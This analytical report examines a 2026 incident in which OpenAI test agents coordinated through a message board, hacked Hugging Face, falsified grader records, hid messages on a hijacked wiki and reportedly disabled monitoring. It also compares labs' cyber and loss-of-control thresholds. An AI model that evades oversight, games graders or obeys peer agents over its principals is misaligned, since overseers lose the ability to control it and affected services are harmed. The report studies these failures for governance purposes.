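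A larger version of the attack would be hard to classify under the incident-management paper's categories. The July agents coordinated without anyone planning it, which the paper counts as accidental, but they did so partly to get round OpenAI's restrictions, which looks adversarial. The paper allows for overlap, but the quick reset it recommends after accidents would have been a mistake here, because later agents regained access using material that earlier ones left behind.

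### What OpenAI, its critics and the sceptics call it

OpenAI's governance framework counts a model's evasion of its developer's controls as loss of control, and the July agents evaded OpenAI's controls for days. Yet the company's August account describes loss of control only as a possibility, with models nearing a level that "could allow for real loss of control". The word "real" suggests that OpenAI reserves the term for something worse. The framework excludes minor harm, so the documents are compatible, but OpenAI could have written that it had briefly lost control and that the harm was limited.

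Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded a little more in an early September interview, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and expected companies like OpenAI to have to slow releases so that their controls could catch up with their models, which implies that the controls are behind. But he was describing the industry's future and did not say that OpenAI had lost control in July.

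Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, went much further in a personal essay in late August. Compared with the known cheating of six months earlier, Cotra wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting with the AI company itself. Cotra argued that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside their developer, and thought they would probably be capable of this within six months. Newer models could then join the operation and help hide it while the company handed them more and more of its work.

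The word "halfway" implies that cheating on a test and taking over a company are points on the same scale. That is partly right, since the agents' projects outlasted the runs of individual agents and some agents gave up their own chances in order to help the group. But they were still working on a test, and Cotra concedes that they made little effort to hide from people. A lasting takeover would need goals that persist after the test ends. Part of what Cotra feared has since appeared. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state's attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Being able to do this is still some way from running a hidden operation.

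Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert and hacker, was suspicious of the whole presentation, calling OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A company that sells AI benefits when people think its models are formidable, so it makes sense to discount how it describes them. But the evidence for the intrusion doesn't depend on OpenAI's account, because Hugging Face found the intrusion and described it from its own records. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

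### What is different about many agents

The agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's servers treated a peer's "GO" as the authorisation it had been waiting for, but the peer had no authority to give it. A manager's approval counts in a company because the manager's authority comes from the owners, whereas the chain of approvals on the message board led back only to other agents.

Agents also deferred to requests to wait. When one agent asked the "swarm" to hold off while it prepared its next step, others reasoned that they should respect the hold and ask that agent for permission. This deference sometimes prevented harm, as when a veto stopped an agent from emailing the owner of a dataset. But an operator can't rely on it unless the agents know whose approval counts, because the next message may be another "GO". OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust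 goals from their peers, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

The agents also divided up the work, with some looking for flaws, others looking for credentials, and others coordinating. OpenAI writes that pooling work across runs took their capabilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved. Pooling also made the agents harder to stop, since an agent's discoveries stayed on the board for the others to use after it had ended or been shut down.

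It is not obvious whether the "system" that was out of control was the model, a single agent or the group, but the group is the best candidate. Nobody at OpenAI was directing it, and its members could not reliably direct it either. One agent complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. The model is a weaker candidate because OpenAI kept possession of its main model throughout and later quarantined the weights, and most of the tens of thousands of agents it had launched never posted on the board. A single agent is also a weaker candidate because each did only a small part of the damage, and some refused to do any.

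Some of the wordings fit a group of agents better than others. The International AI Safety Report refers to "one or more general-purpose AI systems", which covers a group. The EU code and OpenAI's framework refer to "a model", and SB 53 to "a frontier model". Under those wordings, one would have to say that the model was out of control because some of its copies, acting together, were. That is defensible, since a model is not reliable if a few hundred copies of it may attack a company. But it draws attention away from the channel between the copies, which was one of the things OpenAI had to fix.

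It is harder to say whether the group was itself an agent with its own aims. It had ways of making decisions, and some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the "collective". But it also duplicated work, and most of its members were still trying to get past their own graders. OpenAI calls it "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", which seems fair. Whether the group was out of control doesn't depend on whether it was an agent, since a panicking crowd can be out of control without having any aims as a crowd.

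### Changing the facts

The argument for calling the incident a loss of control would be just as good if a single agent had done everything the group did, because OpenAI would have been just as unaware of it. Having many agents did make control harder to keep and to regain. A single agent would have had no peer to talk it out of its doubts, and ending its run would have ended the attack.

Suppose instead that OpenAI had given the agents a message board, as it does in some of its multi-agent training. Their messages would then have been authorised, and staff would have had an obvious place to look, but the attack on Hugging Face would still have been unauthorised. OpenAI would have kept control if staff had been reading the board and could have stopped the agents at the first mention of Hugging Face. If nobody had read it, allowing the messages would have made no difference to whether OpenAI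 had control.

A real incident comes close to the case without harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. Nobody has shown any measurable harm. But if the sleeping driver is not in control even when the car stays on the road, then OpenAI was not in control of its agents either, and Regnier evidently agreed.

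In the last variation, nobody could have shut the agents down, perhaps because copies of the model were running on computers around the world that OpenAI couldn't reach. This would meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, and there would be no dispute over whether an unused off switch amounts to control. SB 53's provision on loss of control would still not apply until somebody was hurt.

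### California's SB 53

SB 53 makes developers report four kinds of critical safety incident, and the July attack does not clearly fit any of them. There is no report of anyone stealing or altering a model's weights. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is on the Act's list of conduct for catastrophic risks, but the harm did not approach 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The provision on loss of control did not apply because it requires death or bodily injury, and no one was injured. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes that requirement to amendments. Without it, OpenAI would have had to decide in July whether it had lost control of a frontier model.

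The remaining category is deception. The Act's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym measures skill at attacking software. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Some of the agents did falsify their records, but they did so to fool a grader, which scores a test and may not count as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no duty to report, because of the gaps in these provisions rather than because it was running a test.

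### The European rules

The EU's AI Act bases its reporting duty on "serious incidents", not on loss of control. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to report these incidents to the AI Office without "undue delay". Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

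Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Next Web identifies two gaps: misbehaviour without concrete harm has no clear reporting deadline, and the duties in Article 55 begin only once a model is on the market, while the model mainly responsible for the attack was never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market, and agents running on it reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. A regulator could start with those acts but would have to show that they were serious on their own.

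It is unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report under Article 55. Article 73, the Act's separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, ties the term "serious incident" to four outcomes, starting with death or serious harm to a person. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not address Article 55. OpenAI's practice does little to clarify the threshold. It filed a report about the German wiki, where nobody had shown any harm, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that it filed none about another incident, known as RubyGems.

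Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the EU AI Office's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the office acted after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office can pursue all of these without deciding whether anyone lost control. However, it may lack the power to do so in this case, because lawyers dispute the AI Act's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported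 that formal investigations could open that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without the safeguards it had promised. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, lists the remedies Bonta seeks, including court orders, the return of money people lost and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

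These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Some overlap with OpenAI's admissions that it left safeguards off its tests, missed early signs and learned of the attack late. OpenAI disputes others, saying that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The accounts also differ on how the company found out. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

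Bonta's complaint treats the attack as both a management failure and a loss of control. Bonta mocks "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests, but also refers repeatedly to "loss of control". These descriptions are compatible, because a company can lose control of agents in a way it should have foreseen. Foreseeability matters more to Bonta's case than whether control was lost, because it bears on whether OpenAI is to blame.

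A criminal case would be harder. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state doing the same thing would probably have broken federal hacking law. But Hutchins points out that hacking a website is a crime only if the hacker does it knowingly, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack at the time. Some of the agents had reasoned that their actions were unauthorised, but a prosecutor cannot charge an AI agent.

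The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The opening of the complaint paraphrases the admission without quoting it, so "lost control" may be OpenAI's phrase or Bonta's. The number is also hard to interpret without a definition. Eighty attacks like the one on Hugging Face would be alarming, but if the agents only briefly went beyond their instructions, 80 cases might be unremarkable for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at a time.

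## How safety frameworks word thresholds for autonomous cyber operations

Capability thresholds let a developer act on what a model could do, not only on incidents its agents have already caused. A threshold for hacking is usually only a sentence or two long, so the wording matters a great deal. OpenAI has published two versions of its cyber thresholds and adapted the second for another document, so readers can see how the wording changed.

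### From the 2023 beta to version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of cyber risk. A Low model could help attackers only with minor tasks such as translation. A Medium model made them much more productive at the main tasks of an operation, for example by more than doubling their speed. A High model could, on its own, develop proofs of concept for valuable exploits against hardened targets, or carry out a whole operation given a detailed strategy. A Critical model could produce working zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

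OpenAI scored each model before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was High or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the document but found it vague in places and thought the Critical thresholds were too high. Taken literally, the first cyber condition may have been impossible to meet, since some programs have no exploitable flaws.

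In April 2025, OpenAI released version 2 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems", a standard a model could at least in principle meet. It also made High easier to reach in some respects, because targets now had to be only "reasonably hardened" and flaws "operationally relevant", whereas the beta had required high-value exploits.

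OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. Medium was the only cyber level defined by how much faster human attackers could work, so a model that only doubled their speed no longer had its own level. This made little practical difference, because OpenAI could already release Medium models. The company also stopped re-running its capability tests on models with safeguards added, an approach it now called flawed. Under version 2, it first judges what the model can do without safeguards, then the safeguards separately.

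In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced another revision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and covered training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the old text dated from 2023. The second condition for Critical, which version 2 left unchanged, does date from then, but the wording for High does not.

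OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* page include an updated Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, but not a new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to deployment but does not replace the framework. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but version 2 was still in force when it designated its Astra model Critical on 1 September.

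### What makes a model High

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways a model could do this. It could carry out whole attacks by itself on targets that are "reasonably hardened", or it could find "operationally relevant" flaws and exploit them without a person doing the work.

The two ways look like examples rather than a complete list, because the word "including" introduces them. A model that let each human attacker do the work of ten would ease the shortage of skilled people, which is certainly a bottleneck, without automating an attack from start to finish. It isn't clear whether OpenAI would call that model High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, assumes OpenAI would not, and calls the threshold vague.

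To show that a model can automate end-to-end operations, testers would have to place it in a realistic network, give it an objective and leave it alone until it succeeded or failed. They would also have to repeat the test, since one success might be luck. OpenAI does not specify a success rate or which defences make a target reasonably hardened. A dental practice that installs its updates is well defended compared with other dental practices, but not compared with banks. If the test network has no staff watching for intruders, success there is weak evidence that the model could breach either.

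For the second way, testers would need to see the model find flaws for itself and turn them into working exploits, but the target would not have to be hardened. "Operationally relevant" presumably excludes flaws that no attacker would bother with, such as one in a program nobody still runs. But a flaw in one small hospital's booking system is relevant to anybody attacking that hospital. If a few such flaws are enough to qualify, the High threshold is lower than it sounds.

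OpenAI must protect a High model with strong security while developing it. Before releasing the model, it needs safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training, monitoring of users or limits on who gets access. It also needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", which it again does not define with a number. This last requirement bears most directly on loss of control, because it applies even when no outsider can use the model.

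### What makes a model Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that a model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find and develop exploits in well-defended systems by itself. The second is that it can plan and carry out whole attacks.

| Wording | Evidence it calls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
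| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on flaws that the software's makers did not know about | How reliably the exploits must work |
| "of all severity levels" | Exploits for flaws ranging from minor to very serious | Whether a model that finds only the most serious flaws would qualify |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Results on a range of well-defended systems that people actually use | How many, and which systems are critical |
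| "without human intervention" | Records of runs in which nobody gave hints or made choices | Whether restarting a crashed run counts |
| "end-to-end novel strategies" | Complete attacks that experts compare with known ones | How new a strategy must be, and new to whom |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Runs that start from an aim, such as stealing payroll records, with no plan | How much background about the target the model may receive |

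The drafters probably meant the phrase about severity as "up to and including the most severe". Read literally, it would place a model that found only the most dangerous flaws below the threshold, because the model had missed the trivial ones.

"Critical systems" usually means systems such as power grids and hospital equipment. Testers can't attack these while people depend on them, so they would have to test copies, or the ordinary software those systems run on. When OpenAI paraphrased the condition in September, it wrote "many well-protected systems" and left out "critical". The expert tests OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system. These are reasonable choices, since much infrastructure depends on both, but someone who read only the threshold might have expected tests on industrial machinery.

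The same paraphrase changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. A model that gets one hint from an expert every few hours would meet the paraphrased condition but not the original. OpenAI quoted the full condition further down, so the paraphrase may just be a simplification for general readers.

The "OR" between the conditions makes the threshold much easier to meet, since the second condition requires neither zero-days nor success against many systems. A model could meet it by combining known weaknesses and stolen passwords in a new way to break into a few hardened companies. Judging what is new would be difficult, because intelligence agencies keep their best methods secret. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the Critical threshold sounds "extremely high", which fits the first condition better than the second.

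When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Development can then continue under those safeguards. The pause can therefore be short or long, and the company decides what the standard is. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that safeguards at this level must cover malicious users and must also cover unauthorised actions the model itself takes during development or after release.

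OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

### The same thresholds in the governance framework

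OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyber offence. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. Tier 2 repeats the two automated routes to High, but OpenAI adds that the model must provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Uplift means how much a model improves what people can do.

This addition makes the threshold depend on who benefits. A model that transformed what a gang of five people could do would easily fit Tier 2, even if it offered little to a large state's hacking agency, which already has the staff. A model that helped only the agency might still be High, since version 2 does not specify who benefits, but it would not be Tier 2 on a literal reading. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 include long, stealthy campaigns and consistent results. These are only examples, but an assessor who treated them as a checklist would apply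 a stricter test than High.

The documents also define severe harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework's figure of $1 billion is at least a hundred times lower. An assessor applying the governance framework therefore has reason to read vague terms such as "operationally relevant" more broadly.

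The consequences also differ. Under the governance framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, but reaching Tier 3 does not halt development the way reaching Critical does. The company calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", although none of them contains a number.

### Why autonomy became the marker

Suppose a criminal gang has five skilled hackers, and each attack takes one of them two weeks. The gang can carry out about 130 attacks a year. A model that doubles the hackers' speed raises this to 260. If a model can carry out the whole attack alone, the gang can run a thousand copies at once, limited mainly by its computing budget rather than its number of hackers.

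OpenAI justifies its High threshold by the same logic, worrying that automation would increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. In the beta, OpenAI had already described the ability to carry out a cyberattack as scarce and generally learned from experience. It added that autonomy would let attackers carry out misuse on a large scale and adapt to attempts to shut it down.

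Speed also matters, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems in only hours, and defenders who work office hours may not notice in time. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that longer autonomous operation was enabling brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries possibilities until one works. The company's best score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, though such scores don't measure persistence and skill separately.

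An autonomous attack also doesn't depend on people who might refuse, lose their nerve or get caught. This connects the cyber thresholds with loss of control, because a model that can attack without human help could do so when nobody wants it to.

Autonomy is also easier to test than the help that people get from a model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR offers as an illustration and not a recommendation, includes a numerical test. A model meets the framework's threshold if it can carry out damaging attacks autonomously for no more than human experts would cost. In practice, METR takes this to mean a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Developers rarely commit to specific numbers. An earlier edition of METR's comparison of safety policies named xAI and Magic as exceptions that relied heavily on benchmark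 scores.

The numbers in METR's example make it easier for outsiders to check a developer's decision, but they don't guarantee that the decision is right. A model might solve half of the eight-hour challenges without being able to complete several in sequence against a defender who is trying to stop it. It might also do badly at the challenges but well at the simpler, more repetitive work that makes up many real attacks.

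### The objection from human-guided attacks

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a problem with the High threshold: AI may greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. If an engineer uses a model's advice to shut down a city's water treatment plant, the residents are no better off because a human made the final decisions. In a real campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did most of the work, by the company's estimate, but people still made a few of the decisions, so on a strict reading the campaign would not show action "without human intervention".

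One reply is that the threshold is meant to catch a change in scale, because the number of attacks is limited as long as they need skilled people. The same commentary suggests that misuse will probably start small and that people will notice it before it grows. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then withdraw it.

This reply works fairly well for ordinary cybercrime, where the damage comes from many attacks. It is weaker for the water plant, where one successful attack is enough, and for models whose weights are public, because nobody can withdraw them. It supports having an autonomy threshold but gives little reason to rely on that threshold alone. OpenAI has partly accepted this by putting uplift into Tier 2, and the word "including" in its definition of High would allow it to count uplift there too.

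### Frameworks that measure help or harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold, which does not mention autonomy. A model reaches it by providing enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold combines uplift with outcomes, because expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

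To apply the threshold, assessors have to estimate what attackers would do. Suppose 200 groups each attempt one major attack a year, each success costs $500 million, and 1% succeed without AI. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, expected damage rises to $3 billion, and the assessors must decide whether the extra $2 billion is severe. The current damage is hard to know, and the other figures are guesses about the future. Still, the threshold concerns the damage people care about, whereas a hacking test measures only skill.

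The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. This reliance matters more for an estimate of expected harm than for a hacking test, because outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test.

When a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which includes protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The company argues that automated defence and social adaptation make even costlier security unwarranted, although states might also want to steal the model. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before an external release. It does not require deployment safeguards against cyber misuse for internal use or further development. The threshold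 would therefore have done little about an attack like the one in July, when the agents were still in testing and no outsider was misusing them. Google DeepMind deals with misaligned models under separate thresholds.

Meta's framework is also based on uplift. Under the *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, a model crossed a threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* introduced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, under which the model need only "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. The new threshold is easier to cross, because a model would not uniquely enable a scenario if attackers could get the same help from a competitor's product.

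Meta made the threshold for its highest level easier to cross and also changed what it promises to do when a model reaches it. In version 1.1, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and nothing could reduce the risk. The corresponding sentence in the new framework drops that explicit promise and commits Meta only to the measures listed for that level.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has its own policy and a separate document for legal compliance. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* describes version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which introduced recurring risk reports, review by outside experts and a public roadmap. The risk reports let outsiders examine Anthropic's reasoning, which is useful when a threshold's wording leaves so much to judgement. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, where it evaluates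 models against capability tiers.

| Threshold | What it mainly measures | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Autonomy, and possibly uplift | Strong security; misuse safeguards before release; misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Autonomy | A halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard; safeguards during development |
| OpenAI's governance framework, Tier 2 | Uplift to small organisations, especially through automation | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
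| OpenAI's governance framework, Tier 3 | Autonomy | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Uplift and expected harm | Recommended Security Level 2+; a safety case before external release |
| Meta, critical threshold | Uplift towards a catastrophic scenario | Listed measures if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | Capability, in tiers | Mitigation of cyber risk |
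| METR's example | Autonomy at a competitive cost | Security against most malicious attackers before development; identity checks for users of advanced cyber capabilities |

Uplift is a comparison, so the result depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), considers extreme cyber thresholds inherently difficult to set, partly because new flaws keep appearing and old ones get fixed. It adds that the skill an attacker uses to find a flaw also helps a defender repair it.

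An example from Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) shows how much the baseline of what attackers can do without a model can change. The example, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A model that identified the flaw before it became public would have helped attackers a great deal, but identifying it today would give them no advantage because ordinary scanners can do the same.

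Google DeepMind avoids some of this drift by comparing its models with a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and less well protected. A competitor's weaker safeguards can therefore reduce the safeguards Google DeepMind needs, without changing whether its model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI allows a similar adjustment, but only on the conditions described earlier, including that it disclose the adjustment publicly.

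### One model under several frameworks

A hypothetical model works best with an experienced hacker who checks on it about once an hour and corrects its mistakes. With its help, a gang of five can do the work of thirty, even against well-defended companies. On its own, the model can break into neglected networks but gets lost in reasonably hardened ones. It finds flaws but seldom turns them into working exploits, and it solves 35% of the eight-hour challenges in METR's example.

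Under OpenAI's 2023 beta, this model would be Medium because it makes attackers much more productive but can't do the harder work alone, and OpenAI could have released it without further safeguards. Under version 2, it is clearly not Critical, and it is High only if the word "including" covers ways of removing bottlenecks other than automation. It fits Tier 2 of the governance framework better, because a sixfold gain for a gang of five is a substantial uplift to a small organisation. OpenAI could therefore classify the same model differently under its two current documents.

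Google DeepMind could find that the model had crossed the company's threshold even though it can't complete a serious attack alone. That would depend on how many gangs were likely to get hold of the model and how much damage they would do. Under Meta's current wording, the model would cross the threshold if it contributed substantially to one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. It probably wouldn't have crossed Meta's threshold under version 1.1, since a gang with enough money could hire another twenty-five people. The model would fall short of METR's example threshold, because 35% is below the required 50%.

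The result under Anthropic's framework would depend on how much weight its tiers give to help for a skilled person. Its draft jailbreak scale suggests the case would be a concern, because it classes a method as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful cyber task. A jailbreak that gave the gang access to this model would meet that criterion.

A model with the opposite profile would break into reasonably hardened companies without any help, but each attempt would use $300,000 of computing, more than human hackers would charge. It would meet the first route to High on a literal reading, although one could argue that an attacker this expensive removes no bottleneck. It would not cross the line in METR's example, which includes a cost condition, and Google DeepMind would probably find little additional harm, because criminals would have no reason to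 use it. If computing then became cheap enough, the model could cross both METR's and Google DeepMind's thresholds without any change in its abilities.

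## Thresholds for autonomy and for evading oversight

Hacking is only one of the skills a model would need to escape its developer's control. It would probably also have to work for a long time without help and keep people from noticing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have written thresholds for these abilities, but they are less settled than the cyber thresholds. OpenAI warns that most of its loss-of-control tiers may still change substantially, and Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026.

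### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

In its governance framework, OpenAI grades models by how well they carry out tasks, deceive people and evade monitoring.

| Tier | Task ability | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
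| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" evasion of human control |

A model may reach a higher tier in one column than in the other. For example, it might write software as well as an expert while its chain of thought shows every plan it makes. Its skill would exceed Tier 1, but it would be too easy to catch to meet Tier 2, and OpenAI does not specify which column decides. Assigning the higher tier would be safer, but it would put every expert-level coding model in Tier 2, and the tier would then indicate little about the risk of losing control.

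Whether a model is in Tier 3 depends on the monitor as well as the model. If OpenAI built a monitor good enough to catch the model's evasions, the same model would no longer fit the description. That is reasonable for a measure of risk, but it means two companies could put identical models in different tiers.

The tiers don't account for what a model tends to do. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", so a model that could do this qualifies even if it never would. OpenAI also applies the framework mainly to models it has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight.

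### Why OpenAI tracks only one kind of autonomy

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI split the earlier Model Autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own capabilities. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm.

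OpenAI tracks only one of these capabilities, self-improvement. Tracking a capability means setting thresholds for it, testing new frontier models against them before release and preparing safeguards. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it offers a plausible path to severe harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

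OpenAI decided that self-improvement met these criteria because it could make AI abilities grow quickly, in ways that would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to undo. It also needs different tests from the other two. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

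Long-range autonomy and self-replication became "research categories" because OpenAI thought its explanations of how they would lead to severe harm were not mature enough. The other research categories are nuclear and radiological capabilities, sandbagging, and undermining safeguards. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than in real use, which makes the test misleading. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with overseeing AI models, and sabotaging safeguards over time. OpenAI defines both sandbagging and undermining safeguards by a model's "ability and propensity", but defines its thresholds for tracked capabilities by ability alone.

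Requiring a capability to be measurable makes sense for most risks but works badly for sandbagging. The better a model is at sandbagging, the less its test scores can be trusted, including its scores on tests for sandbagging. OpenAI's fallback is to treat a cautious upper estimate as the model's actual capability. That is a good rule, and OpenAI could have applied it to a tracked category too.

OpenAI's research categories can still lead to safeguard requirements. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, such as cybersecurity. If testers find that the model can undermine safeguards, or tends to, the company's case for those safeguards must hold despite that finding. For self-replication, the only listed response is to make it a tracked category.

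The definition of self-replication also excludes cases that rely on a tracked capability. A model that spread by breaking into other people's computers, which may be the most likely way, would therefore fall under the cyber thresholds. These thresholds cover whether a model can carry out an attack, but they don't address whether anyone could remove it afterwards.

### Google DeepMind's level for stealth

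Google DeepMind (2025) first addressed the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control by proposing to look for an early form of the reasoning this would require. The April 2026 version of its framework has a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. Situational awareness here means the ability to discover and use details of the setting in which the model is running, and stealth means the ability to get round basic oversight. A model reaches the level when these abilities are strong enough that, without extra measures, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

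This threshold is easier to reach than OpenAI's Tier 2, because it concerns only basic oversight and is met if the company cannot rule the danger out. However, reaching it has fewer consequences. Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, considering the model's propensities and the defences around it. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the chain of thought in high-risk uses. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the necessary propensities.

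It is sensible to use capability to decide when to examine a model closely, and propensity to decide what to do about it. The weak point is that the company must then judge the propensities of a model that may be able to get round basic oversight. The safeguards are also required only for external release and for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, and not for developing the model further.

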